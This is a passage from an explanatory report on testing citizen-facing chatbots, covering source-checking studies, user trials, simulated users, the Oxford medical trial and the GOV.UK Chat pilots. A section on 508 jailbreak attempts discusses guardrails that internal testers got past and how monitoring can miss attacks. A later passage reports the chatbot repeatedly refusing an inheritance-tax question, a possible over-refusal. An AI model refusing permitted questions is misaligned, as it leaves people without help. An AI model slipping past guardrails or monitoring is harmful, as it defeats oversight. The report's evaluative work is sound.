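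Half of the participants used a version of the chatbot with enthusiastic language and emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with it were about twice as high with this version as with the neutral one, after adjusting for other factors. The friendly tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked the sources.

These figures may overstate how often people verify answers. Most people who started the survey left after learning they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to make an effort. The researchers also excluded anyone who chose the chatbot's answer every time and finished in under five minutes, which removed some of the least careful users.

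A chatbot might encourage checking by admitting uncertainty. In a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park added "I'm not sure" to some answers to quiz questions. Participants clicked "View Source" for 70% of those answers and 30% of the others. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of answers when the source matched and 16% when it was unrelated.

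The pilot had only six participants, and its figures fit together oddly. They imply that when people did not check the source, they accepted nearly all the answers with unrelated sources but only about 62% of those with matching sources, although they could not yet tell the two apart. Half of the chatbot's answers were correct, so people who rejected an answer because of its citation could have been rejecting a correct one.

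### Showing the evidence beside the answer

If people rarely follow links, a chatbot can show them excerpts from its sources. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts showed which text supported the answer and took less effort to check. In an experiment by the same researchers, 5,151 people rated screenshots of chatbot answers. Adding source icons had only small effects on people's impressions, and those effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants could not open sources from a screenshot, so the experiment tested only whether appearing to have sources affected their impressions.

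In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested excerpts as a way to check AI answers. Participants reviewed answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found, and marked each one correct or incorrect. About 30% were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

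People checked answers faster with the paragraphs or the explanations than with the full article. Those with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but those with explanations accepted more of the wrong answers. The model was instructed to justify every answer, although its explanations sometimes disputed a wrong one. Explanations written to look for faults might mislead people less. There was preliminary evidence that the full article worked better for complex answers.

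Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people judged factual claims with help from an AI system and could easily inspect the evidence behind its verdicts. They used the evidence throughout, but less often when the system also gave a written explanation. They returned to the evidence when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

The position of the sources on the screen also makes a difference. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question with a chatbot's help. The chatbot showed its sources in one of four ways: in a list behind a button, on cards that appeared when users hovered over a citation, on cards below the answer, or in a sidebar beside the relevant sentences. The hover cards made it easy to check a source without interrupting the task. As the number of citations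 grew, the sidebar group's essays scored higher for critical thinking than the other groups' essays.

An automated system scored those essays, and the scores don't measure whether anyone caught a false claim. Participants also had to watch a video about the source display and cite at least four sources before they could finish. The results are therefore more useful for choosing a layout than for predicting how many people will check sources voluntarily.

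An excerpt can leave out the same text that the chatbot missed, while the full page would include it. If the council's chatbot missed the exception because its software had split the page between two sentences, an excerpt of the retrieved passage will end at the same place. The reader will see "Help is open to people with savings below £6,000" in the council's own words and have even less reason to doubt the answer. Irons and colleagues chose excerpts by their similarity to the answer, which creates a related risk because the text most similar to a wrong answer may not be the text that corrects it.

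Highlighting the evidence on the original page avoids some of this problem. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that links numbered references in an answer to highlighted text on the web page. The surrounding sentences stay visible, so a reader who follows the reference could see the exception next to the general rule.

*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that deals with omissions more directly. It breaks both the answer and its source papers into claims, then lists which of the papers' claims the answer includes and which it leaves out. If the software detected that the council's chatbot had left out "People over 66 face no savings limit", it would list that claim as omitted, but the reader would still have to spot it among other omitted details, many of them irrelevant.

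### What the participants had at stake

The studies counted different actions as checking and gave people different reasons to do it.

| Study | How it measured checking | Reason to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovers and clicks on references | Instructions to judge accuracy; no reward reported |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovers that displayed a web address | None beyond a flat payment of $2 |
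| Law and colleagues | Not measured; the evidence was already open | Instructions to rate accuracy, for about £13 an hour |
| Yazan and colleagues | Addresses of pages opened | A bonus of £0.10 a question on top of £12.50 an hour |
| Sohn and colleagues | Clicks on "View Source" | Had to accept or reject each answer; no reward reported |
| Irons and colleagues | Speed and accuracy of verdicts | Judging the answers was the whole task |
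| He and Liu | Hovers, clicks and citations in the essay | Could not finish without citing four sources |

None of these studies involved participants whose own benefits, health or court case depended on the answer. People might check more when they have something to lose. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. But a worried person with a deadline may also have less time and patience than a paid volunteer, and most of the experiments drew attention to accuracy in a way that a real service does not. The checking rates found in these studies therefore can't be assumed to hold for a council or hospital chatbot.

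The experiment with screenshots suggests that concern alone may not be enough for people to spot wrong answers. Participants were more sceptical of medical answers than of answers about gardening or mathematics, whether or not the answers were correct. Across all three subjects, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 out of 5 on average, and wrong answers 3.63. One of the wrong answers recommended a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. General caution lowers trust in both correct and wrong answers, so people need evidence to tell them apart.

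### Errors that a careful reader still cannot see

Even someone who reads every cited page will miss some failures. If a wrong answer comes from an outdated page, the page matches the answer, so the reader will miss the error unless they notice a date or find the current version elsewhere. A link to the live page would help, because its text would differ from the answer.

An omission can be just as hard to notice when the missing exception is on a different page. Suppose the council states its £6,000 limit on a page about heating bills but puts the exception for people over 66 on a page about help for pensioners. The chatbot cites the first page, which fully supports its answer. A careful reader confirms the limit there and stops, because nothing on that page suggests that the other page exists.

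Opening the source also doesn't help users who left out a relevant personal fact, because the page will support an answer that is correct for someone in a different situation. When a chatbot refuses a question it should have answered, it usually provides no link to check.

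## Trials in which people use the chatbot for set tasks

In a structured user test, the testers write each participant's circumstances, so they know what that person should do. They can then see when someone reaches the wrong decision because they didn't tell the chatbot a fact such as their age.

### Building the test

Testers first recruit people from the intended audience. Staff who built the chatbot are poor substitutes because they already know which facts it needs. Differences within the audience also matter. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (*Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, 2026) gave chatbots to dialysis patients at three South Korean hospitals. Of the 10 patients who had been on dialysis for one to three years, 9 engaged with the chatbot, compared with only 5 of the 18 who had been on it for four years or more. A test with only newer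 patients would have greatly overestimated how many patients would use the chatbot.

Each participant then gets a scenario for which experts have already agreed the right outcome. The council's scenario might read: "You are 70, live alone and have £9,000 in savings. You are worried about your heating bill. Decide whether to apply for help." The right outcome here is to apply.

Participants have to word their own questions. If the scenario told them to ask whether the savings limit applies to people over 66, it would supply the person's age, which many real users leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests usually skip this stage by starting from ready-made cases, and calls the result the "preformulation gap".

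Afterwards, testers ask what the participant would do and why, and score the decision against the right outcome. They ask about satisfaction only after that.

Good scenarios take a lot of work to write, as a trial led by the University of Oxford shows. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors revised ten medical scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to decide what to mention. After three small pilots, the researchers rewrote the instructions and addressed the participant as "you".

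### Observed sessions, timed tasks, diaries and randomised trials

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking as they use the chatbot, while an observer watches. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used think-aloud sessions in which each participant solved three tasks twice. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right and how confident the participant was, then interviewed them about their experience. A session like this can show why somebody stopped reading at "£6,000". However, talking aloud may make people read more carefully than usual, and the sessions take too long for large samples. If a problem affects one user in ten, a 12-person test has about a 28% chance of missing it (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28).

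Timing a task shows whether a chatbot saves effort, but not whether the answers are correct. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 questions each about food stamps, the US benefit for buying groceries. The typical time per question was 37 seconds with a chatbot's suggestions and 38 seconds without them, but caseworkers who saw suggestions got 70% of the questions right, compared with 49% for the others.

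In a diary study, people use the chatbot for their own purposes over days or weeks and note what they asked and what they did next. This can reveal problems that don't occur in a single session, although people forget to make entries and may change their habits because they are recording them. Usage logs and interviews can fill some of the gaps. Chen, Esposito and colleagues used both in a 14-week pilot of a RAG chatbot with citations, with 61 caseworkers (*Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*). About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, and use declined over time. Nava Labs, which built the chatbot, reports that some caseworkers needed it only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others feared passing on outdated rules and wanted a "last updated" date on every answer.

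Unlike these methods, a randomised trial can show what people would have achieved without the chatbot, because chance decides who gets it and who joins a control group. In a small hospital study, *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, the first 12 patients had an ordinary consent talk with a doctor, the next 12 used ChatGPT with a doctor present, and the last 12 used ChatGPT with the hospital's own document. If the doctors became better at these talks over time, the last group would benefit whatever the document contained, a bias that random assignment prevents.

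### The Oxford trial

The Oxford trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to one of three language models or to a control group, which could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

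They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one when talking to participants | Chose the right action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

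Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, and it was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities.

The table shows that the share of cases in which the model mentioned a relevant condition fell by 18 to 32 percentage points when participants, rather than researchers, described the case. The share in which participants wrote down a relevant condition was at least another 31 points lower.

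The scoring may exaggerate the gap between participants and the models working alone in identifying conditions. An answer needed only one match, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a longer list was more likely to be marked correct. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and the models may have listed more. This doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, who answered the same question, or the results for the course of action, where everyone had to pick one option.

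### Thirty conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16, either because the model asked or on their own initiative. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, since patients often don't know which ones matter.

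Some failures began with the model's responses. In two conversations, it gave a correct answer but added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused its answer on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended a partial American phone number and then Australia's emergency number to a participant in Britain.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent very similar messages about symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, so a tester who sent only the first message would have passed the chatbot.

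Participants had trouble recognizing the right condition even when it appeared in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed confident. Another deliberately withheld a fact and later used it to check the model's suggestions, and some participants steered the conversation away from a mistake.

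The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these problems. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The trial supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn by its lead doctor, Rebecca Payne, who says in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". It tested three general-purpose models between August and October 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced them. One of the three, Command R+, searched the open web, but none was a specialised chatbot that answers from a fixed collection and cites its sources. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness, without the fear or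 urgency of being ill themselves.

A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes about phone numbers, but a higher exam score doesn't show whether it would get the patient to mention the missing symptom.

### Trials of specialised systems

Gosciak and colleagues found a large benefit, whereas the Oxford trial had found none. They wrote a correct and an incorrect suggestion for each question rather than using a live chatbot, and controlled how many of each a caseworker saw, so the results did not depend on any particular model. Without suggestions, caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly.

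| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 53% to 73% | 57.1% |
| 80% to 93% | 73.2% |
| 96% to 100% | 76.3% |

Differences in design may explain much of the contrast with the Oxford trial. The suggestion appeared automatically, so caseworkers could not lose information by asking a poor question. It also gave a single answer instead of a mixture of good and bad ones. The researchers asked the control group not to use Google or other tools, while Oxford's control group could search as usual. The 27-point gain from the best suggestions is therefore relative to caseworkers working from memory, who would presumably have scored above 49% with a policy manual open.

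The caseworkers were no better than Oxford's participants at telling good suggestions from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). On the 35 questions for which at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, 38% of the control group's answers were correct. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 19%. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, but only four of the 35 were easy.

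Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even those whose chatbot was always right scored only 65% on hard questions. Gosciak and colleagues think citing policy documents word for word might help motivated caseworkers verify a suggestion, but their experiment had no citations. More than a third of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely, so some might not have opened a citation anyway.

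Hwang and colleagues randomly assigned 45 people on dialysis to a live RAG chatbot that used their medical data, a general one with the same documents, or usual care. The personalised chatbot was designed to ask for missing facts, which the models in the Oxford trial often failed to do. For example, if a patient asked about eating bananas and the system had no recent potassium reading, it would request one before answering, because too much potassium can be dangerous for someone on dialysis.

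After four weeks, patients rated how much more information they needed about their medication and diet on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.93 with the personalised chatbot and 3.86 with the general one. The personalised chatbot's advantage over usual care was not statistically significant, with only 14 people in each group at the end. The researchers estimate a proper test would need 50 to 55 people per group. Patients rated their own needs, so the result doesn't show whether they ate the right food or took their medicine correctly.

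People who already know the field may get more from a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits. The result is encouraging for a hospital that wants a chatbot for its staff, but it provides little evidence about how well one would work for patients.

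These trials don't settle whether current models would do better with the public. Hwang and colleagues' chatbots used GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial. A trial's model is usually old by the time the trial is ready for publication, so an organization has good reason to run a smaller test of its own system.

### Satisfied users and successful ones

User satisfaction is a different measure from task success. A 70-year-old who is wrongly told "no" by a council's chatbot may still give it five stars because the answer was quick and polite. Satisfaction still matters, since people abandon a service they dislike.

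In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), 2,113 people in China used the same medical chatbot. Half of them first watched short video lessons on how to start a consultation, manage their time and end it. Assessors who did not know which group each person was in then read the conversations and scored how well the person understood their own health needs.

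| Average score | With lessons | Without lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of health needs, rated by assessors | 2.95 | 2.34 |
| Satisfaction, rated by users | 4.13 | 4.05 |

The lessons improved awareness by 0.61 points but satisfaction by only 0.08. A team that had measured only satisfaction might have dropped the lessons. Some of the gain in awareness could reflect longer conversations, which gave the assessors more evidence. Both groups used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether it was better than a doctor.

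Trust is also a poor measure of whether people succeed at a task. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People who were more familiar with chatbots were also less accurate when the answer was wrong, so experienced users may not be the safest.

Users can also misjudge whether they succeeded. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop. The chatbot could change bookings and orders, and an automatic check compared the final records with the expected ones. The customers considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check successful. They also considered a third of the passing conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful. Later audits found faults in the benchmark,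 so the customers were probably right some of the time, but their judgements and the automatic check disagree so often that a service needs both.

A single satisfaction score can also hide divided opinions. Caseworkers in the pilot by Chen and colleagues gave their chatbot a Net Promoter Score (the percentage of people who would recommend a product minus the percentage of clear detractors) of 11. Since 40% would recommend it, about 29% were detractors. Chen and colleagues also report that the chatbot improved accuracy by an estimated 40%, but this is the relative size of the 21-point gain in the experiment with prewritten suggestions, not a result from the pilot, where nobody scored the advice that clients received.

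This weakness is common in research on health chatbots. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, the evidence on using them to check symptoms comes largely from what people say they would do. Few studies observed whether people followed the advice or went to a doctor.

### Replacing people with simulated users

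A language model can also play the user. The tester gives it a scenario, and it asks the chatbot questions, reads the answers and states a decision. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a symptom checker on simulated patients, whom bad advice can't harm, before trying it with real ones.

Simulation also saves time and money. The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in all, and took almost eight weeks to collect the responses. Simulated users can repeat a test overnight whenever the chatbot changes.

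The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations in which people used nine language models for help with mathematics or writing, then had GPT-4o play the users. When GPT-4o had only basic instructions, ratings from the simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.61 with people's own ratings for mathematics and 0.55 for writing. Adding a detailed profile of each user's knowledge and style raised these to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of testing with people. However, the researchers built those profiles from the real conversations, so the test with people had to come first. The simulated ratings could also be too high, because a correlation shows only that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

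In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the human participants, and their results did not follow the pattern of the human results. They were also unnaturally consistent, with all ten simulated patients choosing the right action or all ten choosing a wrong one in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

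The researchers then checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for people. If simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on average when choosing an action. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. A hospital that used the simulation to decide which scenarios needed more work would often have picked the wrong ones.

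Zhou and colleagues offer an explanation. They compared 31 simulated users with people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The chatbot completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but it completed more with most general-purpose models playing the customer, and 77.8% with one of them. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and stay polite when something went wrong. Only 1% of the messages from GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of those from people. A simulated 70-year-old would probably state their age in the first message, so the council's test would miss the failure it was designed to find.

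Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not solve this. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Four models trained specifically to imitate users did no better.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same shopping chatbot and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a difference a team could easily mistake for an improvement in its chatbot.

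They then recruited people to do 18 of the tasks, chosen so that simulated customers succeeded half the time overall. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded at nearly the same overall rate, 50.6%, but within each level of difficulty the simulated and human rates differed by an average of 11.7 points. Some of this gap is expected, because tasks selected for very high or low scores in a few runs tend to score closer to the average next time.

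The gap was much wider for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points. They succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and the rate fell to 33.4% among those aged 55 or over. The simulation did not reveal this problem, which matters for a public service because it must also serve people whom its simulator imitates poorly.

Simulated users can still predict the direction of a change. Before their trial in China, Li and colleagues tested the video lessons on simulated patients and found that awareness rose by 1.25 points. With people, it rose by 0.61 points, about half as much.

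Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. A council could test each new version of its chatbot with simulated residents, then ask real residents to try the most promising ones. If the two groups favour different versions, the simulated results are not a sound basis for choosing a version.

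## Public-service chatbots from prototype to live use

Tests with set tasks cover only the situations that testers think of, but a public service has to handle whatever people ask. Its operator can limit the risk by letting in a few users at a time and deciding after each round whether to let in more. The British government did this with GOV.UK Chat between 2023 and 2026 and published many of the results. Alaska's courts also tested a chatbot at length before releasing it, with a much smaller team. For the chatbots of New York City and the US federal government, much of the public evidence comes from journalists who tested them after release.

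### The first GOV.UK Chat experiments

The Government Digital Service, now part of DSIT, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the answers. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes five phases of testing, each lasting a couple of weeks.

Only government staff took part in the first three phases. Experts graded the answers together with the pages the system had retrieved, and their grades helped the team choose the system's components. Colleagues from across government also tried to make the chatbot misbehave, and the team added safeguards against the weaknesses they found.

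A dozen users tried the chatbot in the fourth phase. The results were positive, so the team invited 1,000 people to the fifth. The larger group could reveal much rarer problems. If a problem affects one user in 100, there is an 89% chance that none of a dozen users will meet it, but at least one of 1,000 users almost certainly will.

Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But experts who checked a sample of answers found that accuracy fell short of what GOV.UK requires. In a few cases the chatbot presented false information as fact, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

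At most 16% of the invited users replied to the survey, and those who did may have liked the chatbot more than the others. The team also did not compare the chatbot with GOV.UK's ordinary search, so satisfied users might have found the information just as easily without the chatbot.

### Six criteria and two larger pilots

After the early tests, the team set six criteria for judging new versions, which appear in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026):

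- **Groundedness:** answers strictly follow the retrieved GOV.UK content.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** answers address the question, and the chatbot handles questions outside its scope correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- **Factual completeness:** answers include all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** performance and answers are consistent.
- **Reputational safety:** the service limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

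Each new version had to improve at least one criterion without worsening the others. This can be difficult because declining more questions will probably reduce false statements but also lower the answer rate. Groundedness and completeness also need separate scores, because a fully grounded answer can still leave out an exception.

The team began a web pilot in November 2024, at first for business and trade information. It recruited 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. In October 2025 it gave 641 people a test version of the GOV.UK phone app that included the chatbot, and they asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) lists the methods the team used to study each pilot.

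| Method | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and observation | 99 remote sessions with five timed tasks each | 12 people observed |
| Diaries | 15 people for a week, plus 30 hours of video interviews and observation | None |
| Survey | 576 responses | 45 responses |
| Review of answers | 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope |
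| Usage data | 4,764 user journeys | All 641 users |
| Close reading | 29 conversations | None |
| Speed tests | None | 144 people, with four speeds and three ways of displaying answers |

For the web survey, the team also read the 2,135 questions that respondents had asked, to compare their opinions with their conversations. The team's summary gives no success rate for the timed tasks, in which 99 people with five tasks each could have made 495 attempts. That rate would be more informative than the share of people who were satisfied.

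### What the team changed

The team's accounts link many of its changes and plans to problems found in testing.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Some pages were too long for the prototype to process | Divided pages into coherent sections and kept the headings with them |
| Better search could make answers more accurate | Gave more weight to current and relevant types of document |
| Ambiguous questions sometimes got no answer | Added clarifying questions |
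| GOV.UK did not always contain a complete answer | Allowed partial answers that point to the most relevant guidance |
| Users underestimated the risk of errors | Reduced the introduction to three messages, one of which encourages double-checking |
| Internal testers got past the safeguards | Strengthened the guardrails |
| Some people wanted an adviser with access to their records | Planned a way to transfer users to government departments' support staff |
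| People were more satisfied with faster answers | Considered showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest |

With clarifying questions in place, the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. The team published no earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Answers took an average of 10.7 seconds. Showing the first part of an answer early would shorten the wait, but the team would have to redesign some of its guardrails, because one of them checks the finished answer before the user sees any of it.

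The team also avoids fixes that apply only to particular questions. GOV.UK has far too many pages for that approach, and a fix for one wording might not work for another.

### What 90% accuracy means

Accuracy rose from 76% in the team's earliest benchmark to 90% in March 2026, so the share of inaccurate answers fell by more than half. The team credits both its own work and better language models but doesn't say how much each contributed. It also doesn't say how many answers each figure covers or whether both used the same questions. An easier set of questions could account for some of the rise.

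Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and an answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, accepted incomplete answers in their study of legal research tools.

If the 90% accuracy rate covers only answered questions, then with an 88% answer rate the chatbot accurately answered about 79% of the questions within its scope (0.88 × 0.90). The other 21% would include refusals, which are usually less harmful than wrong answers but still leave people without help.

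User ratings changed much less than accuracy. In the follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, close to the results from 2023. If these percentages come from the 45 responses in the app pilot, the true share of users who find it useful could plausibly be from 59% to 84%. The two surveys also reached different people, so they can't show whether users noticed the improvement in accuracy.

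### The 508 jailbreak attempts

The Government Digital Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts, which try to trick an AI system into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, during the two pilots. It reports that its guardrails prevented them all. A minister gave Parliament the same assurance about the October 2025 pilot, in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister added that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot's language model, had helped with guardrails and red teaming.

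The count is good evidence that the guardrails can stop the kinds of attack pilot users tried. It also suggests progress, because DSIT acknowledged before the web pilot that internal testing had produced jailbreaks.

But the team could count only the attempts it noticed. If it used the guardrails or monitoring software to identify them, an attack that evaded both would look like an ordinary question and be missing from the 508. The success rate among detected attempts would then be close to zero by definition. The team has not explained how it identified the attempts, so the figure is not proof that no jailbreak succeeded.

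Human review could have caught some of the attacks that software missed. In the web pilot, reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, about 4.5% of all questions. If they chose the pairs at random, a single undetected jailbreak had only a 4.5% chance of being in the sample, and if there were ten, there was a 63% chance that the reviewers would see none of them.

A team can estimate how many attack attempts its monitoring misses by having red teamers send known attacks through the live service. If monitoring flags 90% of these attacks, 508 detected attempts would imply about 564 in total (508 ÷ 0.9), of which about 56 went undetected. Some of those 56 might have failed anyway, and the estimate depends on real attackers using methods similar to the red teamers'.

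Even with perfect detection, the true success rate of future attacks could be as high as 0.6%, assuming the 508 attempts were a random sample of them. A public launch may also attract more skilled and persistent attackers than a pilot does. The team calls jailbreaking an ongoing risk and accepts that no application built on a language model is foolproof.

### The launch and the missing threshold

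The team released the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app on March 26, 2026, without publicity, which let the team observe ordinary use before an announcement brought in more people. According to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026), more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on May 14, and the chatbot's performance matched the recent pilot. If it answered even two-thirds of those questions and 10% of its answers were wrong, it gave about 1,000 inaccurate answers in seven weeks.

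One widely repeated example concerned tax-free childcare, a government contribution to parents' childcare costs. *The model is not the service* (Bearing & Course Advisory, 2026), an essay on how organisations adopt AI, describes an exchange reported in The Times. The user asked how a £1,000 rise in income from £99,000 would affect their eligibility. The chatbot reportedly answered that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level. In fact, people lose eligibility when their expected adjusted net income (taxable income after certain deductions) goes over £100,000.

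The childcare example appears to come from Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) attributes it, and another example about capital gains tax, to concerns he raised in The Times. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* adds that he called the answers to tax questions "misleading".

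A rise from £99,000 to exactly £100,000 doesn't cross the threshold, so the chatbot's conclusion could be right for someone with no other income. But the chatbot didn't mention the threshold, so the person could unknowingly lose eligibility through a slightly larger raise or a little interest on savings.

Two months before this report, the Government Digital Service had explained that inaccurate answers often address only part of a question. That description fits an answer that leaves out a threshold, but it doesn't indicate how serious such gaps are. An answer that omits a minor application step and one that omits the £100,000 limit can each count as one inaccurate answer. Bearing & Course Advisory makes the same objection to the 90% figure, because readers can't tell from it whether the remaining errors affect trivial questions or people's tax and benefits.

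Ian Murray, then the responsible minister, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory replies that a member of staff can ask for missing information or pass the case to a specialist, so the fair comparison is between two complete services. That comparison would require a trial in which similar people took the same problems to the chatbot or a helpline, and testers scored the participants' decisions.

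### Outside tests of GOV.UK Chat

LITRG, a British group that campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, tested the chatbot independently in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot answered well when asked whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. The chatbot gave the relevant £10,000 limit and warned that other circumstances might matter. But when the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, it replied that no capital gains tax would arise. The tax office generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

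Another answer gave the necessary warning too late. A tester with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to return their winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating costs. The chatbot began with a confident "No" and only later suggested checking whether the person's income exceeded the £35,000 threshold, which covers all taxable income, not just pensions. Someone who stopped after the first line could reach the wrong conclusion.

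LITRG's results suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%, although the group acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than the government's. The two findings are compatible, because a chatbot can average 90% across all subjects and do worse on tax. Lower accuracy on tax would still be a problem, since tax was among the subjects people asked about most after the soft launch.

The consumer organisation Which? found both refusals and omissions in the chatbot's answers. The chatbot repeatedly refused to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the Which? tester reworded the question. This could be an over-refusal or the intended result of a rule against giving advice, depending on how the service defines advice. In an answer about rental income, the chatbot left out new reporting rules for landlords earning more than £50,000. It explained those rules in detail when the tester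 asked about them directly, so the information was in its source collection.

According to Which?, people who rely on a wrong answer from the chatbot still owe the correct tax and may face a penalty. They are unlikely to get a penalty overturned by blaming the chatbot, because the app repeatedly shows instructions to check the official guidance. Experiments on citations suggest that many people won't check it.

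### Alaska's probate assistant

Probate is the court process for distributing a dead person's property. Alaska's court system wanted a chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), to guide people through it as a staff member would. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that the team planned to finish in three months but took well over a year. The National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, provided an initial grant, and the legal technology company LawDroid built the system.

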